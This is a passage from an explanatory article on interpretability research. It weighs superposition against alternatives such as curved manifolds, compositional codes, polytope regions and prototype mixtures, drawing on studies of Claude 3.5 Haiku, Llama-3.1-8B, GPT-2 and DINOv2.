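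Models can represent quantities along more complicated curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a low-dimensional curved surface. Attention heads twist this surface to estimate the distance to the end of the line. A dictionary divides the surface among latents that are each active for a different range of counts.

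This could make dictionaries greatly overstate the number of features. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary finds 24,000 latents, which divide into 2,000 families of twelve. If each family covers one circle, and each circle takes two dimensions, the circles need only 4,000 dimensions and could all lie in orthogonal planes. If they do, the layer has no superposition, even though the dictionary has almost six latents per dimension. Shi and colleagues report that five kinds of autoencoder used far more latents than dimensions to describe curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B.

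To support this alternative over superposition, researchers would have to group a layer's latents into such families and find that the families' dimensions add up to no more than m. Nobody has shown this for a whole layer, and many latents respond to things with no obvious place on a curve, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Curved features can also be in superposition. A layer of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 2,048 orthogonal planes, so if it represents more circles than that, some of their planes can't be orthogonal to each other. Engels and others therefore proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis in which features can be multidimensional but still share dimensions.

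The circles may not be continuous either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day's position and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

They also tested whether the space between two days represents the time of day, as the earlier work had suggested. Naming a time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction for time of day, outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

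Seven directions in a plane, one for each day of the week, are an ordinary case of superposition if the days are separate features. If the days are instead values of one circular feature, there is no superposition, because the plane represents one feature in two dimensions. Gupta and colleagues found evidence favoring separate states for weekdays, which are discrete to begin with, but they did not test continuous quantities such as color.

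### Composition or superposition?

A layer can also describe a huge number of things by combining a few attributes. Chris Olah, co-author of the 2022 toy-model paper, distinguished this strategy from superposition in a 2023 note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. Both strategies spread a representation over many neurons, but they have different consequences.

Consider 16 objects, made from four colors and four shapes, which appear one at a time.

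| Code | Dimensions | Red circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per object | 16 | 1 on axis 1 | 1 on axis 2 |
| Composition | 8 | 1 on "red" and 1 on "circle" | 1 on "red" and 1 on "square" |
| Superposition | 8 | 1 on axis 1 | −1 on axis 1 |

The compositional code describes objects with eight attributes, four colors and four shapes, and each attribute has its own orthogonal direction. If each of the 16 possible objects counts as a feature instead, the code has 16 features in eight dimensions. Their directions overlap, yet ReLU(red + circle − 1) detects the red circle perfectly. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, 200 dimensions would describe 10,000 objects. A dictionary with a latent for every object would then give a count of 50 features per dimension, even though there was no superposition.

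Compositional and superposed codes generalize differently. Suppose we train a linear readout to detect red objects on examples of every shape except stars. In the compositional code, it can learn to read the "red" axis and will then recognize a red star. In the superposed code, the red star can lie on an axis that no training example used, so the readout has no basis for recognizing it.

Composition also restricts what a linear readout can do. Any linear readout f of the compositional code satisfies

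f(red circle) + f(blue square) = f(red square) + f(blue circle)

It therefore cannot accept the two objects on the left of the equation and reject the two on the right. The superposed code can allow this if each accepted object is paired with a rejected one. Activations that follow this kind of equation and are built from no more attributes than the layer has dimensions would be evidence for composition.

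This alternative weakens some of the evidence from language models. Shi and colleagues point out that the neurons that jointly detect "social security" could each respond to a simpler property of the phrase, so that their sum detects the combination. They also describe an experiment by Leask and others, who trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. The second dictionary had 2,304 directions and explained 55% of the variance in the originals, using about four directions at a time. Leask and others interpreted many of the original directions as combinations of simpler concepts.

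If the model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the second dictionary still has three directions per dimension. But the researchers chose the size of that dictionary too, and the dictionary left almost half of the variance unexplained.

Networks could combine composition with superposition by representing the attributes in superposition. However, describing one object by five attributes activates five features instead of one, which increases interference. Composition also helps less with arbitrary facts, such as which surname belongs to which person.

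### Regions instead of directions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed polytopes as a different unit of analysis. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network computes one linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope.

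A direction can have different effects in different regions. For example, the function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) is zero for negative x, rises as x goes from 0 to 1, and then falls. To predict how an increase in x changes the output, one has to know which region x is in.

Using regions as the units of analysis is difficult because there can be so many of them. Forty neurons can have up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, on/off patterns, so researchers would have to group them. The toy models already include thresholds, so regions and superposed directions can describe the same network. Regions would be the better units if they predicted the effects of interventions more accurately than feature strengths.

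The weekday experiment offers some support. Gupta and colleagues found seven areas where small changes to the activation had little effect on later layers, separated by more sensitive boundaries. But each area extends outward from the center of the circle, so it still corresponds to a direction at a range of strengths. The model's predictions of weekday names also explain part of the pattern.

### Mixtures of prototypes

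Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed another geometry in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision model DINOv2. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and the model adds the averages from several heads. A representation might therefore be a sum of mixtures, such as a mixture of animal prototypes plus a mixture of color prototypes.

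With three prototypes, every mixture lies in the triangle they form. A concept is strongest at its corner, and increasing one weight must decrease another. In the usual account of superposition, by contrast, each feature can grow independently and has no built-in maximum. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could push an activation past a suspected corner. If activations are mixtures, the result should stop behaving like a stronger version of the concept.

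Each separate mixture can hold one more prototype than it has dimensions without any sparsity. For example, the three weights in a triangle can be recovered from two dimensions because they sum to 1, which supplies the third equation. But a layer with many more prototypes than dimensions would still need something like sparsity to tell them apart.

### Does the arrangement need its own explanation?

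Jake Mendel argued in a 2024 post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that a list of features with overlapping directions leaves out important information about how those directions are arranged. If features are independent and equally common and important, swapping any two features' directions doesn't change the toy model's loss. Superposition alone therefore can't explain why the direction for Monday would be close to the one for Tuesday.

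Correlations in the data explain some of this structure, such as the circle of months described earlier, but not the circles in networks that learned modular addition.

The case for a separate theory would be stronger if the arrangement of a language model's features predicted how later layers use them, even after controlling for how often the features occur together. Such a theory could add to the superposition hypothesis without replacing it, since features can share dimensions and still have meaningful positions.
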